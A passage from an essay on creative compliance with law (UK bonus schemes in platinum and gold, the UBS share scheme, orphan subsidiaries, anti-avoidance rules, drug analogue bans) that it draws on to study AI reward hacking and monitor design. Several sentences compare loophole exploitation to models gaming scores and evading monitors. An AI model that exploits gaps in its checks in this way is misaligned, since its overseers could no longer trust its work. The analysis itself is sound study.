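They were right. According to HMRC's manual, officials added assets to the list as they discovered each scheme, and employers eventually resorted to oriental carpets. This real case closely resembles Yudkowsky's hypothetical story of programmers who ban one drug after another. The substitutes were very different objects, but each could hold its value for a day or two and then be converted into cash.

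Employers also exploited the exact wording of the list. Giving an employee an interest in a life insurance policy counted as earnings. Some firms gave employees policies worth about £100, accepted that they owed contributions on that amount, and then paid the bonus into the policy as an extra premium. They argued that this gave the employee no new interest in a policy, because the employee already owned it. The High Court judge in *Tullett & Tokyo Forex International Ltd* (2000) heard that about £350 million was at stake in such cases.

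Between 1994 and 1997, NMB Holdings paid its directors seven bonuses in platinum sponge, a porous form of the metal. It worked out each bonus in cash and bought that value of platinum, which never left a bank in Hong Kong. The next day it transferred the platinum to the directors, who sold it straight back to the dealer. In *NMB Holdings Ltd v Secretary of State for Social Security* (2000), the High Court judge found that the company had chosen platinum sponge simply because the regulations didn't mention it.

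NMB argued that because the regulations listed the assets that counted as earnings, they permitted payment in anything else. The judge rejected this, saying that leaving a gap in the rules open does not amount to permission to use it. He disregarded the fact that the bonuses were paid in platinum and treated them as cash.

By then the regulations had changed too. From April 1995, they covered any asset with "trading arrangements", which let the employee recover roughly what the employer had spent. Bonuses paid in gold, wine and platinum all had this feature, and the judge held that the new wording also covered the later platinum payments.

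In 1998 the government introduced a similar rule for assets that are readily convertible into cash. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) reports that avoidance then moved to more complex arrangements. In the most recent year with figures, people had tried to avoid tax and national insurance on at least £1.5 billion of bonuses.

### The UBS scheme

One such arrangement, which used a tax exemption for employee shares, led to the UK Supreme Court's decision in *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016). Companies often give employees shares that the employees will lose if they miss a target, and such shares are hard to value at the start. A 2003 law therefore exempted these "restricted securities" from income tax when employees received them. The law normally taxed them when the restriction ended, but a second exemption removed that charge in certain cases.

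In January 2004, the Swiss bank UBS used the two exemptions together:

1. It decided how large a bonus each employee should get.
2. It paid £91.88 million for shares in a new Jersey company, at £1,000 each, and gave the employees shares worth their bonuses. The company existed only for this scheme.
3. The shares carried a restriction. If the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, rose more than 6.5% within three weeks, employees would have to sell their shares for 90% of their value.
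4. The Jersey company bought options that would pay out if the index rose that far, which would make up nearly all of the loss.
5. The three weeks passed without such a rise, and the restriction ended.
6. From March, employees could exchange their shares for cash. About half the shares were cashed in at the first opportunity, for £977.50 each.

A tribunal calculated that each employee had about a 10% chance of losing 0.8% of the bonus. On a bonus of £100,000, that is an expected loss of £80, compared with £41,000 in tax and national insurance on an ordinary cash bonus. The designers had planned to remove the risk, but someone decided that "a deliberate near miss" would be better. Presumably they thought a restriction with no possible effect would look too artificial.

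UBS didn't dispute that the restriction existed only to avoid tax. It argued that judges shouldn't add an exclusion for such restrictions when Parliament had left one out of a long, detailed law that dealt with other kinds of avoidance in separate chapters. The Court of Appeal accepted these arguments, and Lord Reed, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, called them forceful.

The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously against the bank. It reasoned that Parliament had created the exemption for shares that were hard to value because of a genuine business condition, and concluded that the law covered only restrictions with a business or commercial purpose. The movement of the FTSE 100 had nothing to do with the employees' work, so the shares weren't restricted securities. In the same judgment, the court rejected a Deutsche Bank scheme in which employees lost their shares if they resigned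 or were dismissed for misconduct within about eight weeks.

Judges who look past the form of a scheme may still accept parts of it. The tax authority wanted the bonuses taxed as cash, but the court didn't go that far, because the employees had really received shares, whose value could change before anyone cashed them in. It ruled that tax was due on the value of the shares on the day employees received them, taking into account any effect of the artificial restriction.

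The decision came 12 years after the bonuses. McBarnet says that people whose scheme fails in court usually escape the penalties and stigma of fraud, because they can say they were applying the law. If they owe only the tax they would have owed anyway, plus fees, trying the scheme costs them little even when they expect to lose. Similarly, in the audit experiments described earlier, taking back only what a cheat had gained deterred models far less than adding a penalty did.

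### Who stopped and who switched

In December 2004, the government tried to discourage switching from one avoidance scheme to another. It announced that future laws against bonus avoidance could apply from that day, even to schemes not yet invented. In *Does Threatening ‘Prospective Retrospection’ of Anti-Avoidance Measures Work in Deterring Tax Avoidance*, Catton and Dwyer depict the earlier pattern as a cycle in which the government closed one scheme and avoidance moved to a new one.

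HMRC's *Evaluation of the Government's December 2004 Announcement* (2009) includes a rare count of how many people stopped avoiding tax and how many switched schemes. Officials examined five years of tax returns from 50 high earners at seven companies, of whom 44 had avoided tax at some point. After the announcement, 16 stopped, 15 changed schemes and three started. The other ten carried on with the same methods. Those who switched often moved from a scheme run by their employer to a partnership that invested in films or energy, and used its losses to reduce their tax bills. The government had partly intended such tax breaks, to encourage investment in those industries.

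The sample was small and unrepresentative, and tax inspectors had investigated most of the people in it, which may be why some of them stopped. HMRC also compared a much larger group of likely avoiders with other taxpayers and estimated that the announcement had raised £110 million in the first tax year and £210 million in the second. But the likely avoiders had begun paying more before the announcement, and a model that allowed for this trend showed no additional effect. HMRC interprets this to mean that the threat stopped people from going back to avoidance, which is plausible but hard to prove.

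### A subsidiary that didn't count as one

McBarnet and Whelan's best-known example comes from company accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' profits, losses, assets and debts in its group accounts, so that investors could see everything it controlled. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

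Companies in the 1980s got around both tests with what became known as an "orphan subsidiary". Suppose A sets up B with the help of A's bank, and B has 100 shares and six directors.

| | Company A | A's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 50 ordinary | 50 preference |
| Directors appointed | 3 | 3 |
| Votes per director | 2 | 1 |
| Total board votes | 6 | 3 |

Company A owns exactly half the shares in Company B and appoints half the directors, so it doesn't control who sits on B's board. But A's directors win any vote by six to three. A can therefore use B to borrow heavily or take large risks, and leave the debts and losses out of A's group accounts. This could raise A's share price, its managers' performance pay and the amount it could borrow.

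An earlier attempt to enforce the letter of the law had made orphan subsidiaries easier to defend. In 1981, a court convicted company directors who had included in their accounts a business they had not finished buying, though they argued that they already controlled it in substance. The government then stated that companies had to follow the specific legal definitions. Companies with orphan subsidiaries later used the case to argue that the law required them to leave these businesses out of their accounts.

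In 1989 Parliament adopted a broader definition, which required a company to include any entity in which it had a "participating interest" and over which it actually exercised control. Legislators refused to define these terms further because they didn't want to give companies new wording to get around.

Some companies found exemptions. Others set up a "deadlocked joint venture", which two companies owned equally. Each owner claimed that it couldn't control the venture without the other, so neither included the venture in its accounts.

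The joint venture was probably a worse arrangement for the companies than the orphan subsidiary. Company A could outvote its bank in the subsidiary, but in a joint venture it needed its partner's agreement, at least on paper. The broader definition didn't stop companies from hiding debts, but it seems to have made them give up some control to do so. In the threshold condition, this is a reduction in the reward for the substitute.

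### The attitude that keeps avoidance going

McBarnet thinks creative compliance has two causes. One is the law itself, because legislators can't foresee everything and words are open to interpretation. The other is an attitude that treats the law as "a material to be worked on" instead of a policy to respect. Someone has to look for gaps and exemptions, and then pay for the legal work to exploit them.

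This is why she doubts that better drafting alone can solve the problem. Broad anti-avoidance principles are one response, but people can find ways around those too. In the early 1980s, Britain's highest court refused to recognize a circle of transactions that produced an artificial tax loss. The judges said the deals had no business purpose and were finished by lunchtime. Designers of later schemes treated these reasons as a new set of rules, so they gave their deals a business purpose, recorded it in the minutes and spread the steps over a longer period.

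The evidence for attitude as a separate cause is weaker than the evidence for the schemes. Interviews can show that lawyers and bankers have this attitude, but those people also had a lot to gain and could afford expert advice. To separate attitude from incentives, researchers would need to compare people with the same incentives and different attitudes. HMRC planned to interview scheme promoters, companies and taxpayers for its evaluation, but dropped the plan because it expected refusals or biased answers.

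McBarnet wants taxpayers and their advisers to judge compliance by the law's purpose. She argues that appealing to good citizenship won't be enough if it only means asking people to comply, because creative compliers say they already do.

Her explanation also helps show where the comparison with AI holds. A company can decide to respect a law's purpose even when a loophole would pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning responds only to the score and involves no equivalent decision. If a model does act on a rule's purpose, that behavior has to come from something else in its training.

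### The case for using the letter

Many lawyers see nothing wrong with using the letter of the law. The High Court's judgment on platinum bonuses quotes an earlier judge, Lord Keith, who held that a taxpayer with two ways to carry out a transaction, one taxed and one not, is generally free to choose the untaxed one. Parliament sometimes wants people to do so, as when it offers tax relief to encourage them to save for a pension.

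Another argument is that fairness requires people to know what they owe before they act, and that the state should bear the consequences of badly written rules because it writes them. McBarnet reports that professional bodies criticized the British courts' approach to avoidance as uncertain and arbitrary, and said it gave officials too much power. The Institute of Chartered Accountants made a similar complaint about the threat of backdated laws, warning that they would create uncertainty for employers. Dunne quoted its briefing to Parliament in *National Insurance Contributions Bill*.

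The UBS case gives this argument some support. Two of the four courts and tribunals that considered the restriction accepted that it worked. Tax Journal's *Employee share-scheme avoidance* (2016) described the decision as a reminder that it is hard to know which tax provisions judges will interpret by their purpose.

But fair notice matters most to people who couldn't have known that they were doing something the law was meant to prevent. The designers of the UBS scheme chose a restriction whose only purpose was to avoid tax, then bought options to cancel its effect. They may have been unsure whether they would win, but they knew they were trying to escape the tax. Cases in which tax is one of several motives are harder. The judge in the platinum case admitted that he found it difficult to see where one earlier decision drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable planning.

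A developer doesn't owe a model fair notice the way a state owes it to citizens. The practical part of the objection still applies, because an unpredictable monitor will flag some honest work.

### Breaking the letter and claiming the spirit

*Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2021) summarizes several later studies of how people justify creative compliance to themselves. Donovan found that companies come to treat creative compliance as normal in their industry, or as something they owe their shareholders. Hall and Holmes found that in-house lawyers felt justified in bending rules to get the job done. These studies support McBarnet's point about attitude, and add that people can learn that attitude at work.

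Meers and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown. They interviewed 47 people in June and July 2020, and 38 admitted breaking the rules. These rule-breakers often said they had kept to the spirit of the restrictions. They worked out what a rule was for and decided that their own behavior wouldn't defeat that purpose. One man gave the example of someone who buys shopping for an elderly neighbor and carries it into her kitchen.

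The researchers call this creative non-compliance. Many of the same people were angry at a senior government adviser who traveled more than 200 miles during the lockdown, and some accused him of using the letter of the rules to defeat their spirit. The government insisted that he had respected both.

The researchers didn't choose their sample to represent the public, so 38 out of 47 isn't an estimate of how many people broke the rules. They also counted a rule as broken if the person thought so, partly because official messages had mixed law with advice and told people to use common sense. Meers and colleagues take the interviewees' commitment to the rules' purpose as genuine, but the interviewees gave their reasons after the fact and had judged their own cases. Someone who wants to visit a friend can find a purpose that the visit doesn't defeat, much as a tax lawyer can find a definition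 that a bonus doesn't meet.

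## General anti-avoidance rules in tax law

British judges had to defeat the platinum bonuses and the UBS scheme by interpreting the particular provisions that the employers had exploited. Many legislatures have given tax authorities and courts a broader power, a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), to cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of tax law but abuses it. A GAAR is a standard that supplements a large body of rules, so officials can use it against a scheme that nobody had thought of when the legislature wrote the law.

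Nearly all the evidence here concerns plan substitution, because taxpayers who want to avoid a tax change their transactions. The main exception is from the 1980s, when some taxpayers also changed the paperwork describing those transactions.

### The British test and its penalty

The Finance Act 2013 contains Britain's GAAR, which it calls a general anti-abuse rule. The rule covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose. Much ordinary tax planning meets that condition, so the arrangement must also be abusive, meaning that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Ross Martin's *First opinion of GAAR Advisory Panel*, a page on a British tax information site, quotes this test.

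Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who considers a scheme unreasonable must also decide whether anyone else could reasonably disagree. If informed opinion is divided, the taxpayer keeps the tax benefit. In the terms used earlier for monitors, Parliament accepted a lower detection rate, p, in return for fewer false flags, f.

The statute lists circumstances for the judge to consider. The main ones are whether the result fits the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the taxpayer used contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the arrangement was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

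Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) explains that HMRC must get an advisory panel's opinion before it can make final adjustments or impose penalties for a scheme it considers abusive. The panel's members come from outside HMRC, and three of them consider each case. Their opinion doesn't bind anyone, but a tribunal that hears the case must take it into account.

At first a taxpayer who lost under the GAAR owed only the tax and interest. In 2016 Parliament added a penalty of 60% of the tax. Suppose that a scheme would save an amount T and that HMRC defeats it with probability q. Before fees and interest, the average gain from trying it is

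(1 − q)T − 0.6qT = T(1 − 1.6q).

The scheme is therefore worth trying if the chance of defeat is below 62.5%. Without the penalty, it would be worth trying at any chance below 100%. The 62.5% figure overstates the deterrent, because a taxpayer who gives up the advantage before HMRC refers the case to the panel doesn't pay the penalty.

### Paying two directors in gold

The GAAR Advisory Panel's first opinion, *Opinion Notice* (2017), concerned a company that wanted to give the two directors who owned it about £150,000 each as a reward.

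Companies had often rewarded staff through employee benefit trusts, which lent them money instead of paying them. In 2011 Parliament responded with rules on "disguised remuneration", known as Part 7A. If a trust lends an employee money, Part 7A taxes the full amount as income, even though the employee has to repay it.

The company's advisers used gold to get much the same result. The company bought gold for the directors and owed the supplier for it. The directors sold the gold immediately and paid the supplier themselves. The company therefore owed them about £300,000, which it credited to their loan accounts. The directors also promised to pay the trust, at some future date, at least what the gold had cost, plus indexation.

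The scheme used gold because Part 7A offers relief to employees who give something in return for an asset. The directors argued that their promise to the trust was worth as much as the gold, so the taxable amount was zero. The company also claimed an immediate deduction from its profits, on the grounds that it had paid for goods. If it had put money into the trust instead, the law would have delayed that deduction until the directors paid tax on their reward.

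Part 7A has a similar relief for assets that pass in the other direction, but unlike the relief the directors used, it excludes anything connected with tax avoidance. Parliament added this other relief late in the drafting, after taxpayers asked for it, and nobody could show the panel a published reason for the difference.

The GAAR Advisory Panel thought that without the unusual steps, the company would probably have funded the trust, which would have lent the directors the money on the same repayment terms. Apart from fees, everyone would have ended up in about the same economic position, but Part 7A would have taxed the loans in full. The panel could see no reason for using gold except tax, since cash would have been more natural and cheaper. It also considered it abnormal for key employees to take over their employer's duty to fund a trust.

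The panel considered the missing exclusion and found it "inconceivable" that Parliament had expected the relief to reduce the directors' tax to zero. It concluded that the scheme exploited a shortcoming and that all three circumstances pointed to abuse, and it added that this conclusion should surprise nobody.

The panel's opinion is hard to plan around for two reasons. First, the panel reached its conclusion without deciding whether the directors really intended to pay the trust, as they insisted and HMRC doubted, so a more convincing promise would not have helped them. Second, the comparison with a trust loan would work equally well for silver or wine, or for gold that the directors kept for a month, so HMRC didn't need a list of assets.

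This was an easy case, though. HMRC's guidance on the GAAR, which the GAAR Advisory Panel had approved in 2013, already included an example of bonuses in platinum sponge and a warning against contrived ways around the disguised remuneration rules. In December 2017 the panel published opinions on two more gold schemes, nearly identical to each other. In one, it described the arrangements as "substantially similar" to those in the July case. The opinions don't show how the test would apply to a scheme that serves a business purpose as well as saving tax.

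### Canada's three steps

Canada's GAAR is older (1988), and courts have applied it to more difficult arrangements. They ask whether the taxpayer got a tax benefit, whether there was an avoidance transaction, and whether that transaction abused the provisions the taxpayer relied on. Until 2024, an avoidance transaction meant one not undertaken primarily for a genuine purpose other than tax.

The first two questions are often easy, and only the third was still in dispute when *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) reached the Supreme Court of Canada. The company began as a drug research business called Forbes Medi-Tech. When it had about six months of cash left, it also had roughly $90 million of past losses and other unused deductions, but no profits to deduct them from. Its finance chief told the board that a buyer might pay 4 to 4.5 cents for each dollar of deductions.

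Canadian law restricts such sales. A company can carry losses forward to later years, but after someone acquires control of it, it can use its old business losses only if it continues the same or a similar business. Control normally means owning enough voting shares to elect a majority of the board.

In 2008 Forbes made an agreement with a venture capital firm, Matco, that avoided this restriction:

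- Forbes moved its business, assets and debts into a new parent company, leaving a shell that held little but the deductions.
- Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a kind of loan, that it could convert into 79% of the shell's equity but only 35% of the votes.
- The parent kept 65% of the votes, and Matco guaranteed it at least $800,000 for those shares. The parent didn't have to sell them to Matco.
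- Without Matco's consent, the shell couldn't issue shares, pay dividends, borrow or do anything except pursue a business opportunity that Matco would find. If the parent turned the opportunity down, it lost the guarantee.

Matco's managing director bought 100 of the shell's shares through his own company, partly to keep the agreement from counting as a unanimous shareholder agreement. Courts do consider agreements of that kind when they decide who controls a company.

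Matco then found an investment manager, Deans Knight, that wanted to buy high-yield corporate debt after the 2008 crash. The shell took the manager's name, raised over $100 million from the public and bought the debt. Over four years it deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and other amounts from its investment profits. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) reports that about $21.6 million in tax was at stake.

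Both sides accepted that nobody had acquired control in the legal sense. The Tax Court thought the arrangement wasn't abusive, because the company had taken part freely. The Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the company by seven to one.

Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament chose to carry it out. Here Parliament used a test of voting shares to prevent unrelated investors from acquiring a company in order to use its losses against profits from a different business. Matco had obtained the practical powers of a majority shareholder without the shares, and the company had new owners, new assets and a new business. Rowe called the company an "empty vessel", according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of the case.

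Justice Côté's dissent raises a problem with any general standard that can override a precise rule. Parliament could have used a broader test of control, as it did elsewhere in the same act, but it chose a test based on voting shares. Côté argued that when Parliament leaves a gap that anyone could foresee, it probably means to, and using the gap shouldn't count as abuse. In her view, the majority had replaced a clear test with judges' impressions of who was really in charge.

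The majority agreed that Parliament preferred the voting test because it was clearer, but reasoned that this clarity was meant to benefit the many transactions that aren't motivated by tax. The disagreement is about what a legislature intends when it draws a precise line. It may want to leave alone everything outside the line, or it may be using the line as an easily applied approximation of something it can't define. The contract supports the majority's reading, because its strangest terms make sense only as ways to stay outside the provision.

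Parliament amended the GAAR in June 2024, and most of the changes apply from the start of that year. A transaction now counts as an avoidance transaction if a tax benefit was one of its main purposes, so a larger business purpose no longer protects it. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. Signs of this include a circular flow of money, an unchanged chance of profit or loss, and an expected tax benefit greater than the expected non-tax return. Parliament also gave the authorities three more years to reassess most undisclosed transactions and introduced a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit. With that penalty, by the earlier calculation, a scheme is worth trying unless the chance of defeat exceeds 80%.

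The economic substance test is aimed at circular schemes. It would be harder to apply to Deans Knight, whose investors put more than $100 million at real risk. In that case, the court had to consider the purpose of the restriction on losses.

Australia's rule, Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, relies more on a comparison with what would have happened without the scheme. A court asks whether someone entered into the scheme for the sole or dominant purpose of getting a tax benefit, and it measures the benefit against that alternative. Some taxpayers won by arguing that they had received no tax benefit, because without the scheme the tax would have been too high and they would have done nothing. In 2013 Parliament told courts to ignore tax costs when deciding what the taxpayer would otherwise have done.

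### How a principle turns into rules

Before 2013, Britain's main defense against artificial schemes was a principle that judges had developed, starting with *Ramsay* in 1981. That case involved a circle of transactions that produced an artificial loss. McBarnet lists the scheme's many steps, which centered on two loans.

The taxpayer made two equal loans at 11% interest to a company it owned, with an option to change the rates. It then raised one rate to 22% and cut the other to zero. The 22% loan became more valuable, and the taxpayer sold it at a profit that it claimed was tax-free. Owing that loan made the company worth correspondingly less, so the taxpayer claimed a loss on its shares in the company. The profit and the loss roughly cancelled out, but the taxpayer wanted to deduct the loss from its taxable gain on a farm it had sold.

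The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that judges could look at such a series of steps as a whole. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), it extended this approach to planned chains of transactions that had lasting effects but included a step with no business purpose.

Tax planners responded by recording a business purpose in the minutes and spreading out the steps of a transaction. Where the minutes gave a new reason for the same deal, only the wording changed, but spreading out the steps changed the transactions themselves. According to McBarnet, planners also built in contingencies so that nobody could say the outcome was fixed from the start.

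In *Craven v White* (1988), the House of Lords ruled for the taxpayers by three to two because the final sale had not been practically certain when they took the first step. Taxpayers could therefore benefit from leaving the last step of a scheme uncertain. But in 2004 the House of Lords disregarded a risk of failure that the parties to another scheme had deliberately included, because the risk had no commercial purpose. Judges can therefore counter this kind of adaptation, but here it took them 16 years.

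Judgments are only one source of new rules. After the early cases, the Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, negotiated with lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies over how far it would apply the new approach. Accountants also often asked the Revenue's technical office for informal advice on "hypothetical" or "no-names" transactions. Officials didn't like ruling on these, but they learned from the questions what planners were working on. Planners learned from each answer where the boundary lay, and they could treat officials' failure to challenge a practice as approval.

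Accounting followed a similar course. The British standard FRS 5 required companies to report the substance of their transactions as well as the legal form. It took nine years and four drafts to complete, and demands for guidance led to detailed examples, which some readers treated as new rules. Company law also had an overriding principle that accounts must give a "true and fair view". Some companies claimed to meet it by putting the fair version in the notes and leaving the misleading numbers in the main accounts. Analysts and banks calculate their ratios from the main accounts, so the notes did not correct those ratios.

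In 1999, an official Australian review called for the authorities to make clear when the general anti-avoidance rule would apply, without "mapping the minefield" for avoiders. McBarnet argues that this only restates the problem, because a statement clear enough to reassure honest businesses also helps everyone else work out how far they can go before the rule applies.

Britain's 2013 GAAR has no formal clearance procedure, so planners cannot use one to find out which transactions are allowed. But they can read the worked examples and panel opinions that HMRC publishes. Canada's 2024 amendments make published material even more useful, because a taxpayer can avoid the new penalty by showing that it reasonably relied on guidance or court decisions about an identical or almost identical transaction. This protects people who followed official advice, but it also gives planners a reason to copy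 an approved transaction as closely as they can.

Examples also help the authorities, as the platinum sponge example did in the gold case. A principle becomes harmfully rigid when people treat an example as the boundary of the law. The added features can also make avoidance less attractive, since a scheme that takes six months and carries a real chance of loss is worse for the planner than one that takes a few hours.

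### Why enforcers hold back

Britain's GAAR took effect in July 2013. The panel gave its first opinion in 2017 and had given four by the end of that year. Part of the delay is due to the time that tax returns and investigations normally take, but tax authorities also have reasons to use a general power sparingly.

A tax authority's main risk in using a general anti-avoidance rule is that it might lose in court. When a court rejects an ordinary claim, the authority loses the tax from that scheme and its copies, but a narrow interpretation of the general rule weakens the authority against every future scheme. An accounting regulator told McBarnet and Whelan that "a daft judge can kill a standard". After *Ramsay*, the Inland Revenue required its inspectors to get permission from head office before using the new principle, so that a weak case wouldn't test its limits.

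*GAAR panel's first ruling* (Tax Journal, 2017) predicted that HMRC would be similarly cautious and refer schemes that small firms sold to many clients, so that it could build a record of success without risking defeat over large corporate deals. The early opinions fit this prediction.

Enforcers may also think their power is too strong. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began checking British company accounts in 1991, could make directors personally pay the cost of correcting misleading accounts. Its chairman called its powers "draconian". As of McBarnet's 2001 account, the panel had said it would use the true and fair principle to override creative compliance but had never done so. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company. It worried about overriding something Parliament had written into law, and regulators in its position also risk judicial review and claims for compensation.

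Tax authorities face accusations of changing the law after the event, as Australia's tax office did when it challenged artificial investment schemes. A general anti-avoidance rule isn't formally retroactive if it was in force when the taxpayer acted, but a decision under it can still change the tax on a transaction from many years earlier.

An untested power can deter people because they don't know how far it reaches. This deterrent effect ends if the tax authority uses the power and loses. It also fades if the authority never uses the power, because tax planners begin to suspect that officials doubt it would work. The best policy is probably to use it occasionally in strong cases, which is roughly what HMRC seems to have done.

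### Whether GAARs reduce avoidance

The broadest study, *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024), examined countries that introduced or strengthened a GAAR. It used stacked difference-in-differences, which compares the change in tax avoidance among firms in each of these countries with the change over the same period where the rule stayed the same, then combines the comparisons. Avoidance fell significantly after a country introduced or strengthened a GAAR. It fell most among firms that had previously avoided the most tax, and in countries where the taxpayer has to prove that an arrangement is legitimate.

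An earlier draft, *The general anti-avoidance rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2020), used a simpler regression and estimated that a GAAR raised firms' reported tax rates by at least two percentage points. With a two-point increase, a company with $100 million of profit and a 25% rate would pay about $27 million instead of $25 million.

The draft also linked a GAAR to an increase in corporate tax revenue of 0.6 to 0.7% of GDP, which looks too large. Rich countries typically collect about 3% of GDP in corporate tax, so this increase would mean about a fifth more revenue, while the increase in tax rates implies less than a tenth more. Countries that adopt a GAAR often tighten other rules as well. The draft controlled for several of these, but something other than the GAAR was probably also raising revenue.

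The draft measures avoidance by a company's reported tax rate, which includes tax the company expects to pay later, so it misses schemes that only postpone tax. The sample also leaves out firms without a profit. The draft identified heavy avoiders by their low tax rates in the three years before the GAAR. Some of those firms would have returned to a more normal rate anyway, which would make the GAAR look more effective against them than it was.

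Two studies of single countries also found reductions in tax avoidance. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010 and found less avoidance after China introduced a GAAR in 2008. But China replaced its whole corporate tax law on the same day, and the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

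*Profit Shifting from Services and Manufacturing* (Sitkiewicz, Białek-Jaworska and Kędziora, 2025) uses Polish tax records of payments such as dividends, royalties and interest to about 111,000 foreign recipients. Its main estimates imply that payments were 54 to 60% lower under Poland's GAAR. There are good reasons to doubt such an enormous effect. The rule came into force in July 2016, but the study counts only 2018 and 2019 as years with a GAAR, so the estimates include the effects of anything else that changed in those two years. The study also measures all such payments, many of which have nothing to do with avoidance.

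The Polish study contains one possible sign of substitution. The GAAR appeared to reduce profit shifting except through interest, and the mix of payment types changed from 2018 onward. Companies may have moved profits into interest payments when other methods became riskier. Just as possibly, most of the interest was paid on genuine loans, which a GAAR shouldn't affect.

None of these studies follows individual firms from one avoidance method to another, so they can't show how much of the reduction comes from firms giving up avoidance. A lower total does rule out complete substitution, at least among the methods the measure covers. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Koch, Rehrl and Spengel (2026) write that studies of GAARs generally find significant reductions, but the two they cite are the Chinese study and Cowx and Kerr's, so that claim adds no independent evidence.

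The clearest evidence of substitution comes from related rules. Many European countries tax a parent company on certain profits of its subsidiaries in low-tax countries. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that, within Europe's single market, countries could apply this tax only to "wholly artificial arrangements". The ruling exempted subsidiaries with real economic activity. Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, found that affected multinationals then increased the share of new subsidiaries they set up in low-tax countries by 28%.

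They also studied countries that first adopted such rules, including the exemption, after a 2016 directive. Firms spent more on staff in their existing low-tax subsidiaries but did not invest more in buildings or equipment, and their staff costs in high-tax countries fell. The firms had apparently moved just enough activity, at least on paper, to qualify. Like the planners who added a business purpose after *Ramsay*, they supplied the feature that the test required. The same response might work less well under a GAAR, where that feature is only one consideration and does not by itself qualify a firm for an exemption.

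Firms can also move avoidance to places that the new rules don't cover. *The Effect of Global Anti-Tax Avoidance Efforts on Sub-National Profit Shifting* (Gaul and Schulz, 2026) found that when international rules became stricter, the more strongly affected multinationals expanded in low-tax areas within a single country. The study is about international rules in general, not general anti-avoidance rules specifically.

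GAARs may also discourage legitimate activity. Cowx and Kerr, in *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, examined GAARs and two more specific types of rule. Each type reduced the growth of foreign investment into the country that adopted it by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points. The results were similar when they excluded money that only passes through a country. Some of the lost investment may have been worthwhile only because it avoided tax, but the rest is a loss caused by the rule, like the coding skill a model fails to learn when a monitor flags its honest work.

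### The rule-of-law objection

Poland's first GAAR came into force in 2003, but the country's Constitutional Tribunal struck it down in May 2004, largely because it was too vague for taxpayers to know what it prohibited. Critics of GAARs elsewhere make the same complaint and add that a vague power lets officials choose whom to pursue. *Blurred Lines* (Ding, 2023), written after *Deans Knight*, warns of a "results-driven" GAAR, under which a court condemns a transaction for its outcome even though every step complied with the law.

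Supporters answer that safeguards can limit the discretion. In Britain, HMRC must prove that an arrangement is abusive, and the double reasonableness test gives the taxpayer the benefit of any serious doubt. Both sides can send written arguments to the panel before HMRC makes a final decision, and the panel publishes its reasons with the names removed. Canada's Supreme Court requires the abuse to be clear. Its majority in *Deans Knight* accepted that a general rule always brings some uncertainty, but thought the test's structure kept this within reasonable limits.

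The panel is a good answer to the worry about officials. An inspector who dislikes a scheme must put the case to three outside experts, and HMRC has to consider their opinion, though it can disagree. The panel is only a partial answer to the worry about vagueness, because a taxpayer can't ask it for an opinion before acting. This hardly mattered in the gold case, since the directors' advisers could have read the warnings in the guidance. In *Deans Knight*, the company warned investors in its prospectus that the authorities might successfully challenge the deductions, but no adviser could have been certain of the answer in 2009, since the judges who later heard the case disagreed about it.

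The safeguards also limit what the GAAR can catch. Because the test is not met when informed people disagree about an arrangement, it works best against crude schemes like the gold purchase. The British rule would have been much harder to apply to the arrangement in *Deans Knight*, which a specialist tax judge had examined in detail and found acceptable.

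## Rules against standards, tested on bans of new drugs

Drug law, like tax law, requires lawmakers to choose between rules and standards, and it offers a way to compare the two. A chemist can often change a banned drug slightly and get a legal one with much the same effect. Britain and the United States have responded with four kinds of ban: on listed drugs, on anything similar to a listed drug, on a whole chemical family, and on almost anything that affects the mind.

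Most of the evidence here concerns plan substitution, in which a seller switches to a new molecule. In a few cases, sellers kept the product and changed only the label.

### Costs, rare cases and certainty

Kaplow treats the choice largely as a matter of cost. A rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a court has to do so again afterwards. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S and s. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases, n, satisfies

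n > (R − S) / (s − r).

In an invented example, a government can spend £500,000 studying a drug and adding it to a list, or £100,000 writing a standard. Each prosecution costs £1,000 under the list and £21,000 under the standard, where the prosecutor needs expert witnesses. The list is cheaper overall if there are more than 20 prosecutions.

Rules are therefore the better choice when conduct is frequent, but drug sellers can change how often it occurs. If they drop a drug as soon as the government lists it, the government has paid £500,000 for a rule that covers hardly any cases, and it has to pay again to list the replacement drug. A standard may cover both drugs at no extra drafting cost.

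Kaplow treats this question as separate from how detailed a law is. A speed limit is a simple rule, while Britain's GAAR is a fairly detailed standard.

David Weisbach, a tax scholar, added an argument about avoidance in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A simple rule usually gets common transactions right and a few rare ones wrong. Those errors become a problem because taxpayers look for the cases that the rule gets wrong, and those cases stop being rare. Hardly anyone would have used a share restriction like UBS's without a tax exemption to gain from it. Lawmakers who rely only on rules have to keep adding more to deal with such cases. If courts can also apply a standard against abuse, the rules can stay simple.

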